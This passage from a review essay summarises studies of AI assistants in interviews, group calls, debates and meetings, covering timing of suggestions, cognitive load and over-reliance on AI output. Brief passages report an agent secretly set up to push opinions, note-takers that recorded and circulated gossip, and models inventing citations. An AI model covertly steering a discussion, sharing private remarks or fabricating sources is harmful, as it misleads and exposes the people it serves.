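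In conversation, a delay of 3.3 seconds is about 16 times the usual gap and nearly as long as the silence in the video of Linda. Some waits for the on-demand version were probably longer than reported, because the paper gives a standard deviation of 6.7 seconds, which is impossible if every delay fell between 0.24 and 5.5 seconds, as it also reports. On five occasions, the proactive version left people waiting for a suggestion that never came.

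Many participants described awkward pauses, although an interviewer can avoid silence during a delay by asking something else or nodding. The interviewee couldn't see the reason for the pauses. "To them, it's like, 'What's happening?'" one participant said. Another focused more on when the interviewee would finish, so that she could press the button, than on what the interviewee was saying. Some good suggestions appeared too late to use because the conversation had moved on.

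The study shows that interviewers worried the pauses were damaging their relationship with interviewees, and that this worry took attention away from the interview. It can't confirm the damage, because nobody measured how long the silences were or asked real interviewees how they felt. Faster models should shorten the wait, but people will still need time to read.

### Why good suggestions were harder to handle

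Suppose the founder mentions that two of her shops lose money every winter, and the analyst is about to ask whether the leases would let her close them. If the panel suggests asking about the founder's favourite bread, the analyst can ignore it at once. If it suggests asking how much the shops earn in December, the analyst has to remember her own question and decide which matters more while the founder is still talking.

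The assistant's alternative to her discount rate was also hard to judge, but it stayed on the screen until she was ready. On the call, she may miss part of the founder's answer while she compares questions. One participant said it was like "having a conversation with two people", and concluded that "the better it is, the higher the mental workload."

Participants described several reasons for this:

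- An interesting question could tempt them away from the topic. One called this the "shiny object" problem.
- After rejecting a good suggestion, some kept wondering whether they had missed a better interview.
- A ready-made question could push out a half-formed one. One participant said that the AI's idea could "paint over" her own.
- Some felt that they were competing with the software, and one felt "inferior" when its question was better.

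Some good suggestions were more demanding than others. Participants found it reassuring when the AI proposed something they were already about to ask, and a ready-made sentence helped some of them when their minds went blank. The hardest suggestions seem to have been good ones that differed from the interviewer's own plan, and participants also valued these most. One experienced interviewer said that the benefit lay in the 10% of suggestions, or perhaps only 2%, that were really new.

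This is a problem for designers because a better model may produce more of the suggestions that are hardest to handle. Filtering out everything unexpected would make the panel easier to use but remove much of the reason for having it. The panel could instead save unexpected suggestions for a pause between topics, when the interviewer has no question of her own that she might forget. Liu and colleagues propose a similar approach, holding back less important suggestions when the interviewee is talking about something emotional, but they haven't tested it.

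### Complaints of overload, but no higher workload score

Participants filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each interview, and their scores did not differ significantly between the three. That seems to contradict the participants who described "juggling" and said that dividing their attention took "a lot of energy".

There are several ways to explain the difference:

1. **The AI may have reduced some kinds of effort and added others.** Participants said that it helped them remember details and word questions, as well as giving them more to read and judge. A questionnaire about the whole task would record only the balance.
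2. **Practice may have hidden an increase.** The interview without AI always came first, when people were still getting used to the setting and the interviewee. If the next two would otherwise have felt easier, the AI could have added load without pushing the scores above the starting level.
3. **The questionnaire may have missed short bursts of load.** Ten hard seconds can spoil a question without changing someone's verdict on a 13-minute interview.
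4. **The sample may have been too small.** With 18 people, a modest difference could easily go undetected.
5. **The complaints may concern a few memorable moments.** The researchers asked about cognitive load in the final interview, so people had a reason to search their memories for it.

The first explanation fits what participants said. It also gets some support from InterFlow, another assistant, which Liu and colleagues cite as reducing interviewers' load. InterFlow helps with note-taking, timekeeping and following the script, and it highlights points to explore without writing the questions, so it may remove more work than it adds. But because the ProbeAssist study used a fixed order, practice is just as plausible, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

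Participants asked more questions in longer interviews and did not report a clearly higher workload, so their complaints don't show that the assistant made interviewing much harder overall. Researchers could test whether it creates short bursts of load by varying the order of all three interviews, then replaying the recordings and asking participants to rate their effort at particular moments.

### When the assistant has a voice

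ProbeAssist never spoke, and participants strongly rejected the idea of it questioning interviewees directly. In a group call, an AI can take a turn like anyone else. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how an AI's on-screen prominence affects the discussion. Eighteen pairs of friends, partners or colleagues acted as consultants to an imaginary school and discussed three topics, for 12 to 15 minutes each, with a GPT-4o agent called Lisa.

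Each pair tried three arrangements. In "Roundtable", Lisa sat at a virtual table with the pair, appeared the same size as them, and could speak uninvited. In "Peripheral", it appeared smaller and away from the table, and could only raise a hand until somebody invited it in. In "Breakout", it was not in the shared call, but each person could leave for a private room to consult it.

Lisa's rules for speaking uninvited show how hard it is to fit software into the timing of human conversation. Lisa could start only after at least three seconds of silence, and the program muted it as soon as a person began to talk. Three seconds is a long pause in a lively discussion, so pairs who talked quickly gave it no chance to speak. It could also raise a hand with an audible ping, and the program made it do so if it had been silent for more than two minutes, even if it had nothing relevant to say.

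Still, participants seldom ignored Lisa's raised hand altogether. Even the pairs who talked fastest invited it to speak when the conversation paused. Participants knew that the software had no feelings to hurt, but they were also mindful of each other. One admitted to being more polite to it because "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans."

Pairs spent part of their conversation managing the agent. They told it to wait ("Hold your horses," one person said) or to interrupt less, and discussed how to use it. Even when everything the agent contributes is useful, this talk takes time away from discussing the school.

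Giving people control didn't solve the problem. In the Peripheral arrangement, most pairs noticed the raised hand and invited Lisa in earlier than they had meant to, often out of curiosity. They then usually left Lisa in the discussion, even when it frustrated them. Removing Lisa took only a click, but could also mean negotiating with a partner, who might ask, "Why'd you kick her out?" Some pairs argued with Lisa at length after they had already agreed with each other. Most Peripheral discussions ended up much like the Roundtable ones.

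The private rooms kept the AI from interrupting, but people had to leave the shared conversation to use them and then report back. Some also used the rooms to prepare arguments against their partner. In one pair, both people separately asked Lisa to help defeat the other's argument. In the shared conversation, by contrast, people often tried to restore the balance when the agent sided with one of them.

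Overall NASA-TLX scores didn't differ between the arrangements. But the researchers had given one person in each pair a mild opinion to start from and the other a strong one, and on the mental load part of the questionnaire, those with mild opinions reported a higher load in Roundtable than in Peripheral. The researchers suggest that Lisa tended to reinforce the stronger opinion, so the other person had to follow its arguments while feeling outnumbered. This explanation is only a guess, but the result shows that a group average can hide who is struggling.

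The experiment had no discussion without AI, so it can't show whether Lisa made the conversations better or worse. The researchers also secretly programmed Lisa to push an opinion on each topic, which probably caused some of the arguments. Talking to an AI in a group was new to most people, so their politeness towards it may fade with practice.

### Reading instead of listening

A whole team can struggle to split its attention between people and text. Zhang, Sun and An (2025), in *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?*, observed 22 design students in Shenzhen, China, during three classroom debates. Each team of five had one laptop with ChatGPT 3.5, which was already outdated. The students sent ChatGPT 59 messages, and its answers averaged 640 words.

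Such an answer takes more than two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and each side in the debate had five minutes for its opening arguments. One student said that processing the AI's many ideas left "no time for personal thinking". Teammates' questions kept interrupting the student operating the laptop, who was trying to think about the AI's response.

Another student said that debating used to be more about listening to the other side for openings, but "Now, we're more focused on AI's content". This is the study's main evidence that people listened less, but it is one person's impression and concerns listening to opponents, not teammates. The student who had found no time for personal thinking also complained that a speech meant to sum up the team's discussion had turned into reading out the AI's script.

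The study had no debate without AI for comparison and didn't measure how much of the other side's argument the students remembered. The students were also learning to debate, and many were beginners. A lawyer or manager who knows the subject might read less and listen more, or might be just as tempted by a ready-made reply.

The AI also helped some conversations. Students said that when nobody had an idea, its text gave them something to discuss, and even its absurd suggestions filled awkward silences. So the same long answer might help a stuck team during preparation but distract it five minutes later, when the opponents are speaking.

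### Talking in front of software

People may also change what they say because software is listening. In the study of recorded meetings, non-managers told Chen and colleagues that they feared the AI would judge them off-topic in front of the team. The pairs who were polite to Lisa also worried mainly about other people's opinions. But some ProbeAssist users felt judged when its panel advised them to move on, even though they were alone in the room and the interviewee couldn't see the panel. One said that having her questions graded would be like being "in an exam".

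An AI that comments on people's behaviour doesn't necessarily change it. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) describes a virtual co-host that encouraged people in meetings to include quieter members. Participants rated their meetings more highly with the co-host, but it didn't change how they behaved. One dominant speaker saw its message that some people hadn't felt comfortable speaking, but was still satisfied with his or her own conduct.

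AI note-takers, which record ordinary meetings without offering opinions, are a more common case. Confluence (2026), a newsletter, warns that recording meetings with AI alters the dialogue. That is plausible, but there appears to be no controlled study of whether or how it does.

Read AI, a company that sells a note-taker, makes the largest claim. Its *With AI in Meetings, Women Speak Up 9% More Than Men* (2026) reports that women speak 9% more than men, relative to their numbers, when AI is present. The Persistent's *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More* contrasts this with other studies in which women spoke 25% less than men. The company and its research partners suspect that people are more careful to let others speak when they know their words will be captured and shared.

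The comparison can't establish that, because the two figures come from different meetings, and companies that use note-takers may differ from others in size, industry or how they run meetings. To support the claim, Read AI would need to compare the same teams with and without the software.

People have reason to be careful what they say around AI note takers. The transcripts preserve jokes, offhand remarks and statements that the speaker corrected a moment later, as beSpacific's *All Those A.I. Note Takers?* (2026) notes in a summary of a New York Times article, and lawyers may be able to demand them in a lawsuit. But people also forget that the software is there. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) describes assistants that stayed on a call after some employees had left, recorded the others gossiping, evidently off guard, and emailed the transcript to the whole team.

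Agreeing to be recorded also doesn't mean that people will speak freely. *AutoMeet* (2025) surveyed people at a car engineering company about recording meetings to produce AI minutes, on the condition that the recordings were then deleted. Most of the 41 respondents would agree to this. As reasons against recording, 12 people mentioned confidential or sensitive information, and four said they simply felt uncomfortable. The survey had no question about whether people would hold anything back while being recorded.

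The most direct account of self-censorship comes from outside meetings. *I, Robot?* (2025) includes the seven-month diary of a person who communicates through a speech device and logged what they said with it to personalise an AI. Within two weeks, the diarist was avoiding certain words and phrases. To complain about a neighbour, the diarist went back to an old notes app that kept the remarks out of the log. The diary covers one person's everyday life, so it is weak evidence of how often employees hold back in work meetings.

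It is difficult to measure whether a note-taker makes people hold back, because researchers normally find out what people said by recording them. Researchers could switch a note-taker on for a random half of a team's meetings and, after every meeting, ask people anonymously whether they had held anything back.

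## Fitting an assistant into a group discussion

In the hypothetical meeting about the March launch, the assistant's answer reached six people at once in a shared chat window. It could have arrived a few minutes later, as a line in a sidebar, or on only one person's screen. The choices of timing, form and audience depend on each other, because a badly timed message does less damage if people can easily ignore it or only one person sees it.

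### Counting everybody's minutes

If a message would save one person 4 minutes when she wants it and waste 1 minute when she doesn't, then under Horvitz's rule the assistant should send it when the chance that she wants it is above 20%. In a group, a message that one person wants can waste everyone else's time, so the calculation has to include the whole group.

Suppose only the newcomer needs an explanation of the customs rule. A public message saves her 4 minutes but takes 1 minute from each of the other five people, so the group loses a minute even if she is certain to want it. If all six need the explanation, a wanted message saves 24 minutes and an unwanted one wastes 6, so the threshold is 6 ÷ (24 + 6), again 20%.

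In general, if a message could help *k* of the *n* people who see it, speaking is the better bet when

*p* > (*n* ÷ *k*) × *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Here *p* is the probability that those *k* people want the message, *b* is what each of them gains if they do, and *c* is what each person who doesn't want it loses. In a meeting of six, a message that could help three people should appear only if the chance that they want it is above 40%. The threshold is 60% for two people and 120% for one, so the assistant should never publicly post a message that could help only one person.

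A private message to the newcomer doesn't interrupt the other five people, so the threshold falls back to 20%. Private messages are therefore better when few people need the help and the software can identify them. If it can detect only that one of the six is lost, and picks somebody at random, it will be right 17% of the time, which is slightly too rarely to be worthwhile. Private messages are a poor choice when everybody needs the information, because the recipient then has to interrupt the others to pass it on, or may not bother.

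Minutes are a crude measure of a message's value, because a message that stops six people from committing to an impossible launch date is worth far more than the time it takes to read, even if five of them find it annoying.

The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose all six people in a group need the customs date. Posting it during their argument about shipping saves each person 4 minutes, or 24 in total. Waiting until the argument ends saves each person 5 minutes, or 30 in total, because nobody loses track of the discussion. But the message is useless if the group sets the launch date before then. If the chance of that is 10%, waiting saves 27 minutes on average. Waiting is better than posting immediately as long as that chance is below 20%.

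### Why relevance is not enough

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models choose when to join a group conversation. Its benchmark, PITCH, uses 35 typed conversations among groups of two to four people, many of them recruited through universities. The groups discussed a research question in 21 conversations and planned a trip or an event in the other 14.

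After chatting for 15 to 25 minutes, participants reread the conversation and wrote factual messages that could have helped them, using a search tool and AI if they wished. Everyone in the group then marked the ideal place for each message and the range of acceptable places, or said it should not appear at all. This produced 384 messages and 1,091 judgments.

People often disagreed about the best moment for a message. All members of a group chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of the messages, although they all found at least one turn acceptable for 77%. Some disagreements arose because a message suited more than one moment. A suggestion about snacks, for example, suited the moment when food first came up and also a much later one, when the group returned to the subject. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a model as correct if it chose any participant's ideal turn.

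The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations. In the live version of the task, a model received the finished message and then saw the conversation one turn at a time. At each turn it decided whether to post the message, and a decision to post was final. In an easier version it could see five turns ahead, and in the easiest it could read the whole conversation before deciding. They also gave the live task to people who had not taken part in the conversations.

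| | Hit somebody's ideal turn | Fell within somebody's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Outside humans, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random placement | 3.7% | 25.5% |

In live use, the models' errors were mostly from speaking too early. They placed 46.4% of messages before any participant's acceptable range began and only 1.0% after every participant's range had ended. On average, they spoke about a quarter of the way through a conversation, while participants wanted the messages about halfway through.

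The models' reasoning suggests why. Wang and colleagues used another AI model to classify the reasons that 13 of the models gave when they decided to speak. In 92.8% of cases the reason was that the message fitted the current discussion, and in only 0.14% did the model explicitly consider waiting for a better moment. In the launch meeting, the customs date becomes relevant as soon as somebody mentions selling abroad, and it is still relevant during the argument about shipping and when the manager opens his plan. Relevance rules out many bad moments but doesn't distinguish between these three, and a model that speaks at the first relevant moment will usually be early.

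The design of the test also makes early mistakes likely. To post a message at turn 21, a model must first stay silent for 20 turns. With a 3% chance of wrongly posting at each of those turns, it would post too soon in about 46% of cases. The outside humans faced the same difficulty and were early 39.7% of the time.

A working assistant might do better than the live figures suggest. In PITCH, the model has a finished message from the first turn, before the group has raised the subject. An assistant that answers spoken questions can't post the customs date until somebody asks about it. It could still answer at a bad moment, but it would avoid one large source of early messages.

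The comparison with humans is also uncertain. The outsiders made only 192 placements, so their lead of 4.7 percentage points over the average model could easily be due to chance. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, picked an ideal turn 32.8% of the time, well above the outsiders' score. The participants chose the ideal turns with the whole conversation in front of them. Nobody tested how well they would have done live, and they might also have struggled.

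In a group chat, software could wait for a few more messages and then insert its own a little further up. Five turns of lookahead would raise the share of ideal placements by only 3.4 points, so a short delay evidently doesn't reveal enough about where a conversation is going.

### When to stay silent

PITCH starts with messages that participants thought would help. An assistant in a real meeting first has to decide whether the group needs help at all. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProACT*, propose a procedure for this, in which a model looks for eight kinds of breakdown in the conversation:

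- conflicting goals or preferences
- uncertainty about what the group needs to decide
- a plan without an owner, a deadline or a next step
- a forgotten constraint
- drift away from the goal
- an argument that keeps repeating itself
- a dominant or missing voice
- a commitment that ignores important risks

The assistant shouldn't speak just because it has found a breakdown, since the group may already be repairing it. The manager makes a risky commitment when he enters the March launch without checking the customs date, but if a colleague has just asked him about customs, the assistant should leave the matter to her.

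Yang and colleagues tested the ProACT procedure on 3,244 points in group conversations. Three quarters came from real software discussions and meetings, and the rest were synthetic. AI models labelled whether an assistant should help or stay silent at each point, and two doctoral students reviewed the doubtful cases. The final set had equal numbers of both labels. At the points labelled for silence, GPT-5.4 spoke every time without ProACT and 39.3% of the time with it.

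That is a large improvement, but the baseline was easy to beat because the plain model was only asked to write the next reply. The labels are also debatable, since the AI model that graded the results rated only 34.8% of the plain model's replies inappropriate, even though all of them came at points labelled for silence.

Judging by the published figures, ProACT also stayed silent at about 28% of the points labelled for help. The grader accepted most of these silences, often because people were already answering each other. A human study could check whether participants agree.

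Half of the test cases called for help, but in an ordinary meeting the share is probably much lower. If 5 turns in every 100 called for help, ProACT would produce about four useful messages and 37 unnecessary ones at the rates in the test. It might do better in an ordinary meeting, where turns that need no help could be easier to recognise than those in the test. But an assistant that listens to every turn needs a very low rate of false alarms to be tolerable.

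### An agent in live groups

Both tests used finished conversations, so they can't show what people do after an assistant speaks. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, added an agent to live typed chats. Groups of four or five baseball fans predicted the results of 34 upcoming professional games, with four and a half minutes per question. For each question, a random half of the groups had the agent, which could search the web and post facts without being asked.

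The assistant's timing depended on urgency. It could answer quickly if somebody asked it a question or expressed a specific doubt, but it waited longer after its previous message when it had only useful background to offer.

Groups with the agent picked the winning team 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for groups without it, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). On a finer measure that also took account of the predicted winning margin, groups with the agent had a 25% smaller error (p = 0.006). The agent made no significant difference to predictions of whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' figure, which were right 41.2% of the time with the agent and 44.9% without it.

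Schumann and colleagues suggest that the fans knew too little about run totals to use the agent's facts. That is plausible, but the difference in how much the agent helped with the two types of question also falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

The human members each sent 0.66 messages a minute, with or without the agent. The agent sent 18% of the messages in its groups, so people there had about 22% more messages to read in the same time. In a survey, 82% of respondents called its contributions timely. The researchers conclude that the agent didn't disrupt the flow of conversation, but their evidence is limited. They didn't measure workload or attention, and people can keep typing at the same rate while missing more of what others write. Typed chat also makes disruption easier to avoid, because the agent can post a message without talking over anyone.

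The trial also doesn't show that the timing of the messages helped. It had no comparison group that received the same facts on a sheet at the start, and such a group might have done just as well. Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, the company whose chat platform and agents the trial used. Still, the trial is rare evidence that unrequested messages can improve both what a group decides and how people feel about it.

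### From a quiet cue to a direct question

The form of a message affects how much it disturbs people who don't want it. After their study of recorded meetings, Chen and colleagues proposed combining the quiet display with the intrusive questions. The assistant would begin with a quiet cue, such as a change of colour, then show a light notification, and ask a direct question only if the group badly needed one. Twelve of the 15 participants talked about matching the strength of the help to the need. One would have let a three-minute digression pass, but wanted the AI to step in after a long one. Another thought the best time for a question was two thirds of the way through the meeting, because the group would know by then what needed fixing and still have time to fix it.

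In the launch meeting, the assistant might first show the customs date in a sidebar. When the conversation turned to the launch date, a small notification would point to it. The assistant would address the whole group only if the manager was about to enter March in his plan and nobody had looked at the sidebar. It would then ask whether the customs date allowed a March launch.

Horvitz's rule supports this approach, as it did the fading tags in the writing editor. But the assistant still has to judge how urgent the need is, and the results from PITCH suggest that models tend to decide too early that they have a reason to speak. It also has to interpret silence, because people who don't react to the sidebar may have missed it, or may have read the date and decided that it didn't matter. In the second case, a louder message would only annoy them. A dismiss button would help the software distinguish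 the two cases, but somebody would have to stop and click it.

*Observe, Ask, Intervene* tested a small version of the escalation that Chen and colleagues didn't test. 68 students in 12 groups had half an hour on a video call to rank 15 items by their usefulness on a lifeboat. Seven of the groups had a virtual co-host, a simple program that tracked how long each person spoke. It privately asked the quieter members whether they had felt able to express themselves and whether somebody else's behaviour had held them back. It also invited them to send the host anonymous feedback. Depending on the answers, it sent private advice to the host and to the person who had talked most.

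Four of the 17 people who received questions found the co-host distracting, and 10 did not. But their patience was limited. Fourteen answered at least one question, 11 answered the first two, and only seven answered all three. Only one of those seven had any feedback for the host. Nearly all interviewees preferred a program that asked before acting. Some said they would want it to ask even if it could read their feelings perfectly, because they wanted to keep control.

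A short yes-or-no question therefore seems manageable, at least for people who aren't saying much. It might be harder on the person who is speaking. To avoid burdening speakers, the co-host held its advice until the recipient's microphone had been quiet for five seconds.

### Sending it to the organiser first

Six of the 15 participants in the study by Chen and colleagues wanted prompts to go first to the meeting's organiser, who could decide whether the group should stop to discuss them. A bad prompt then interrupts one person instead of the whole group. But the organiser is often the busiest person in the meeting, and may also be causing the problem that the prompt is about.

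The co-host's advice to hosts shows how that can go wrong. All four hosts who received it looked at the messages or at their charts of speaking time, and none felt they had to change anything. One had done 69% of the talking and finished in about 13 minutes, when the typical meeting lasted 28. This host still believed that everybody had had a say, reasoning that anyone with something to add would have added it.

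Some of this advice was not prompted by a complaint. The co-host rarely intervened on its own, so the researchers triggered the advice themselves in two groups, and those hosts may have been right to carry on. But one person dismissed the advice while another member of the group was deeply frustrated. Of the three people who had talked too much and were sent messages, two missed all of them, although reminders arrived every four minutes.

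The students accepted that a host should see information about everybody, since a host is responsible for giving people a chance to speak. One added that a boss who disliked you could use the information against you. The hosts were fellow students chosen at random, so the study is weak evidence of how employees would react if their manager saw the charts.

### Letting the group vote

A vote moves the decision from the organiser to everybody. Nine of the 15 participants in the study of recorded meetings liked it as a safe way to say that the group should pause and think. Others worried that people could use votes to disrupt a large meeting, or that nobody might vote in a quiet one. One participant preferred a button that would let anybody suggest a pause, and Chen and colleagues report that some wanted it to be anonymous.

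Voting takes time even when the answer is no. If six people each take 15 seconds to read the question and choose, the vote uses a minute and a half of their combined time before they discuss anything. That is reasonable before a decision about a product launch, but excessive for a digression that would have ended by itself. A majority can also outvote the person who most needs the pause, for example when a newcomer is lost but the other five are following the argument and vote to continue.

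Chen and colleagues suggest that everybody could give their views while one accountable person, such as the organiser, makes the final decision. This would give the newcomer a way to speak up without handing control of the meeting to the software. This arrangement remains untested, because the co-host study collected people's answers but didn't let the group decide anything.

### Keeping it private

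Another way to protect people from embarrassment is to show a prompt only to the person it concerns. Six participants in the study of recorded meetings wanted this, particularly for meetings with senior colleagues. One said it would then be easier to admit the AI was right, because nobody else would know who had strayed from the subject. Four valued public prompts, which keep everyone aware of how the meeting is going.

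*Observe, Ask, Intervene* found the same wish for privacy, even among people who were annoyed with a dominant speaker. But private criticism was easy to explain away. The researchers think that people change their behaviour when they expect others to judge them, which would explain why dominant members talked less in an earlier study when a display showed speaking times to the whole group. They suggest telling people that a private message will become public if they ignore it, or that it comes on behalf of a real colleague. Either might make the advice more effective, but the first would also bring back the fear of exposure that made people want privacy, and the second could lead people to search for the colleague who complained.

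People have less reason to reject help with what to say when they receive it privately. In *ChatMuse*, Zhou, Frangi and colleagues (2026) tested such help with 18 people in six groups who talked face to face. One person in each group wore a mixed-reality headset, which adds text to the wearer's view of the room. An AI agent followed the conversation and showed the wearer short suggestions, such as background facts or a sentence to say. Each group had three discussions of about 15 minutes: one with the headset but no suggestions, one with suggestions, and one with suggestions that adapted to how long the wearer had looked at earlier ones.

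Speaking time was more even with the full system in all six groups. The average spread between members' shares fell from 17.5 percentage points without suggestions to 6.1. In a group of three, that is roughly the difference between shares of 56%, 30% and 14% and shares of 41%, 33% and 26%. The simpler version had no such effect (the average spread was 17.7 points), which is puzzling because most wearers noticed no difference between the two versions. The result may depend on the full system's adaptation to the wearer's gaze, but with only six groups, it needs to be repeated before it is relied on.

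Workload scores did not differ significantly between the three discussions, but one wearer said she had to translate the suggestions into her own words, and another found that they changed too often. The agent could stay silent, but it offered help in 88% to 90% of its decisions. A third wearer worried when no suggestion came, so fewer suggestions would not have pleased everyone.

The others couldn't see the suggestions, and most said they could barely tell when the wearer had help. Some did notice a change, describing wearers as "less genuine" or as giving a speech, and one group remembered an abrupt return to the official topic during a chat about places to visit. A private prompt can therefore still disrupt the discussion for the rest of the group, because they hear what the recipient does with it. In the launch meeting calculation, the newcomer's five colleagues lose no time while she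 reads, but they may lose a minute if she then asks an AI-suggested question that they had already settled.

The headset itself probably made these conversations less natural because it hid part of the wearer's face. The groups also discussed set topics, such as a holiday in the Caribbean. Nobody assessed whether the more even discussions were better.

### Thinking about goals before the meeting

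Some help can come before a conversation, when nobody else is waiting. In *What Does Success Look Like?* (Scott, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2025), 18 employees of a global technology company each discussed up to three upcoming meetings with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since surpassed. For about 10 minutes per meeting, the assistant asked what they wanted to achieve and what could go wrong, and then wrote a summary.

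In a survey after the meetings, several people said they had been better prepared. One had sent the summary to the other attendees, who all brought topics to discuss. Another had thought through a fallback plan with the assistant and ended up using it.

The time spent using the assistant is easier to control here than in a meeting. If the organiser of the launch meeting spends 10 minutes with the assistant, the group recovers that time once each of the six people saves a little under two minutes. If all six use it for 10 minutes, they spend an hour in total, and each has to save 10 minutes to recover it.

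Preparation has other drawbacks. Some participants expected that setting their aims in advance would make them less flexible in the meeting. Several disliked typing out background that their colleagues already knew. Sharing a list of possible problems could offend people, and one participant compared it to treating them as schoolchildren. A clear idea of the goal was sometimes no use to people who were only attending, because the organiser controlled the meeting.

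The AI's contribution is hard to judge. A researcher was on the call throughout and also asked questions, and all of the participants told the researcher more than they typed to the assistant. The study had no comparison group, so 10 minutes of writing in a notebook might have worked as well. In the randomised trial by Tankelevitch and colleagues, a short survey before meetings made no clear difference. A conversation with follow-up questions about vague answers may do more than a survey, but nobody has compared the two.

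The best time to ask is also uncertain. Participants said that an organiser who finds a problem 10 minutes before a meeting can't change much, while one who thinks about it a week ahead may find that the situation has changed. Topics for regular team meetings sometimes appear only an hour beforehand. Participants thought the questions would be most useful before important or unpredictable meetings, and the March launch meeting was one of these. If its organiser had considered the day before what could delay the launch, she might have looked up the customs date herself, leaving no question for the assistant to answer.

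## Accepting AI output without checking it

A well-timed message helps only if someone reads it. In the launch meeting, the project manager entered March in his plan without taking ten seconds to read the message about customs. Skipping a message usually does no harm, so people get into the habit and also skip the ones that matter.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

A check is worth making if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than the effort it takes. Let *t* be the time a check takes, *p* the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would catch the error, and *H* the time that an undetected error would cost. Checking pays when

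*p* × *d* × *H* > *t*

Suppose the analyst valuing the bakery chain has an assistant extract figures from the founder's documents, and it gets 2% of them wrong. Checking a figure takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors. One figure is the number of parking spaces, which she wants only for her files, and a mistake would take half an hour to fix. Checking it saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 30 minutes, or about 30 seconds, so she can reasonably skip it. If the annual rent is wrong, however, she will have to redo the valuation and explain the mistake to the client, which will take 40 hours. Checking the rent saves an average of 38 minutes for 5 minutes' work, so accepting it unchecked is over-reliance, even though the figure will be right 98 times in 100.

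Some papers define over-reliance differently. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites a narrower definition, under which people over-rely only when they accept an incorrect recommendation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses a broader one, under which users over-rely when they rely on a language model more than its capabilities warrant. Experiments mostly count the wrong answers that people accepted, because those are easy to count, so they leave out cases like the manager's, where the message was correct.

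### Why people stop checking

The analyst doesn't know any of the numbers in the formula, but she knows that a check will take 5 minutes now and that its benefit is uncertain and probably weeks away. With an error rate of 2%, there is an even chance that the first 34 figures will all be right. By then she may have concluded that checking is a waste of time, even though it is still worthwhile for rent, if not for parking spaces. Once she stops checking, she also stops finding errors, so she has little reason to become less confident.

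The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took a little extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more to AI output as it becomes harder to verify independently.

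Checking AI output carefully can take up the time that AI was supposed to save. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages between patients and their doctors. AI-drafted replies often created more editing work than they saved, partly because doctors had to catch irrelevant or inaccurate medical details before sending the replies. A doctor in a hurry could save time by checking the drafts less carefully.

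Fluent writing also hides errors. A colleague who is unsure of the rent will probably hesitate or say so, but an AI model can state a misread figure as smoothly as a correct one. The researcher Steven Shaw says that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). This confident tone probably encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes the bias worse.

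Citations can be especially misleading, because they look like evidence that somebody has already checked. The company GPTZero examined a KPMG report about AI agents and concluded that only five of its 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, according to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI*. Looking up all 45 at two minutes each would have taken an hour and a half. Fortune (2026) describes a book with more than half a dozen misattributed or invented quotes. Its author, Rosenbaum, had disclosed using AI tools. These cases show that obvious errors can reach publication, but they are weak evidence of how often people check, because they come to light when something has gone wrong.

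Mental load makes it even easier to accept output without checking it. To doubt a figure, the analyst has to remember something that conflicts with it, and she may not have the working memory to do that while following three other threads. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites some evidence that cognitive load is a key factor in automation bias. If so, an assistant that gives people more to read may also make them worse at judging it.

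### What 319 workers reported

The survey by Lee and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, is the main evidence on when knowledge workers think critically about AI output. Its 319 participants all used generative AI at work at least weekly. They described 936 real examples of this use and, for each one, said whether they had thought critically and how the AI had changed the effort involved.

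Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. Their confidence in the AI and their confidence in themselves had opposite associations with it:

| One-point rise on a five-point scale | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| Confidence that the AI can do the task | −50% |
| Confidence in doing the task without AI | +30% |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output | +36% |

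If a person has a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI is associated with a drop to about 43%, and one more point of confidence in their own ability with a rise to about 66%. General trust in AI had no clear association with critical thinking once the analysis included confidence in the AI's ability to do the particular task, so a worker may think highly of AI in general and still check its legal citations.

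The result for self-confidence has at least two possible explanations. People who know a subject may notice problems that others miss, in which case training people in the subject would help. Or people who think highly of their own judgement may also like to describe themselves as critical thinkers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of self-confidence is subjective and that their analysis doesn't establish cause.

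In their free-text answers, people described spending less effort on gathering information and more on verifying it, and less on solving problems and more on fitting the AI's answers into their work. They also described moving from carrying out tasks to what Lee and colleagues call "stewardship", guiding the AI and remaining accountable for the result. One lawyer quickly got relevant laws from ChatGPT but had to verify them by hand because it tended to make things up to support his argument.

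Most people still felt that AI saved them effort overall. Respondents reported less effort in 72% of the examples that involved recalling information and 55% of those that involved evaluating it. They reported more effort in 16% of the evaluation examples, compared with 4% or 5% for each of the other five kinds of thinking in the survey.

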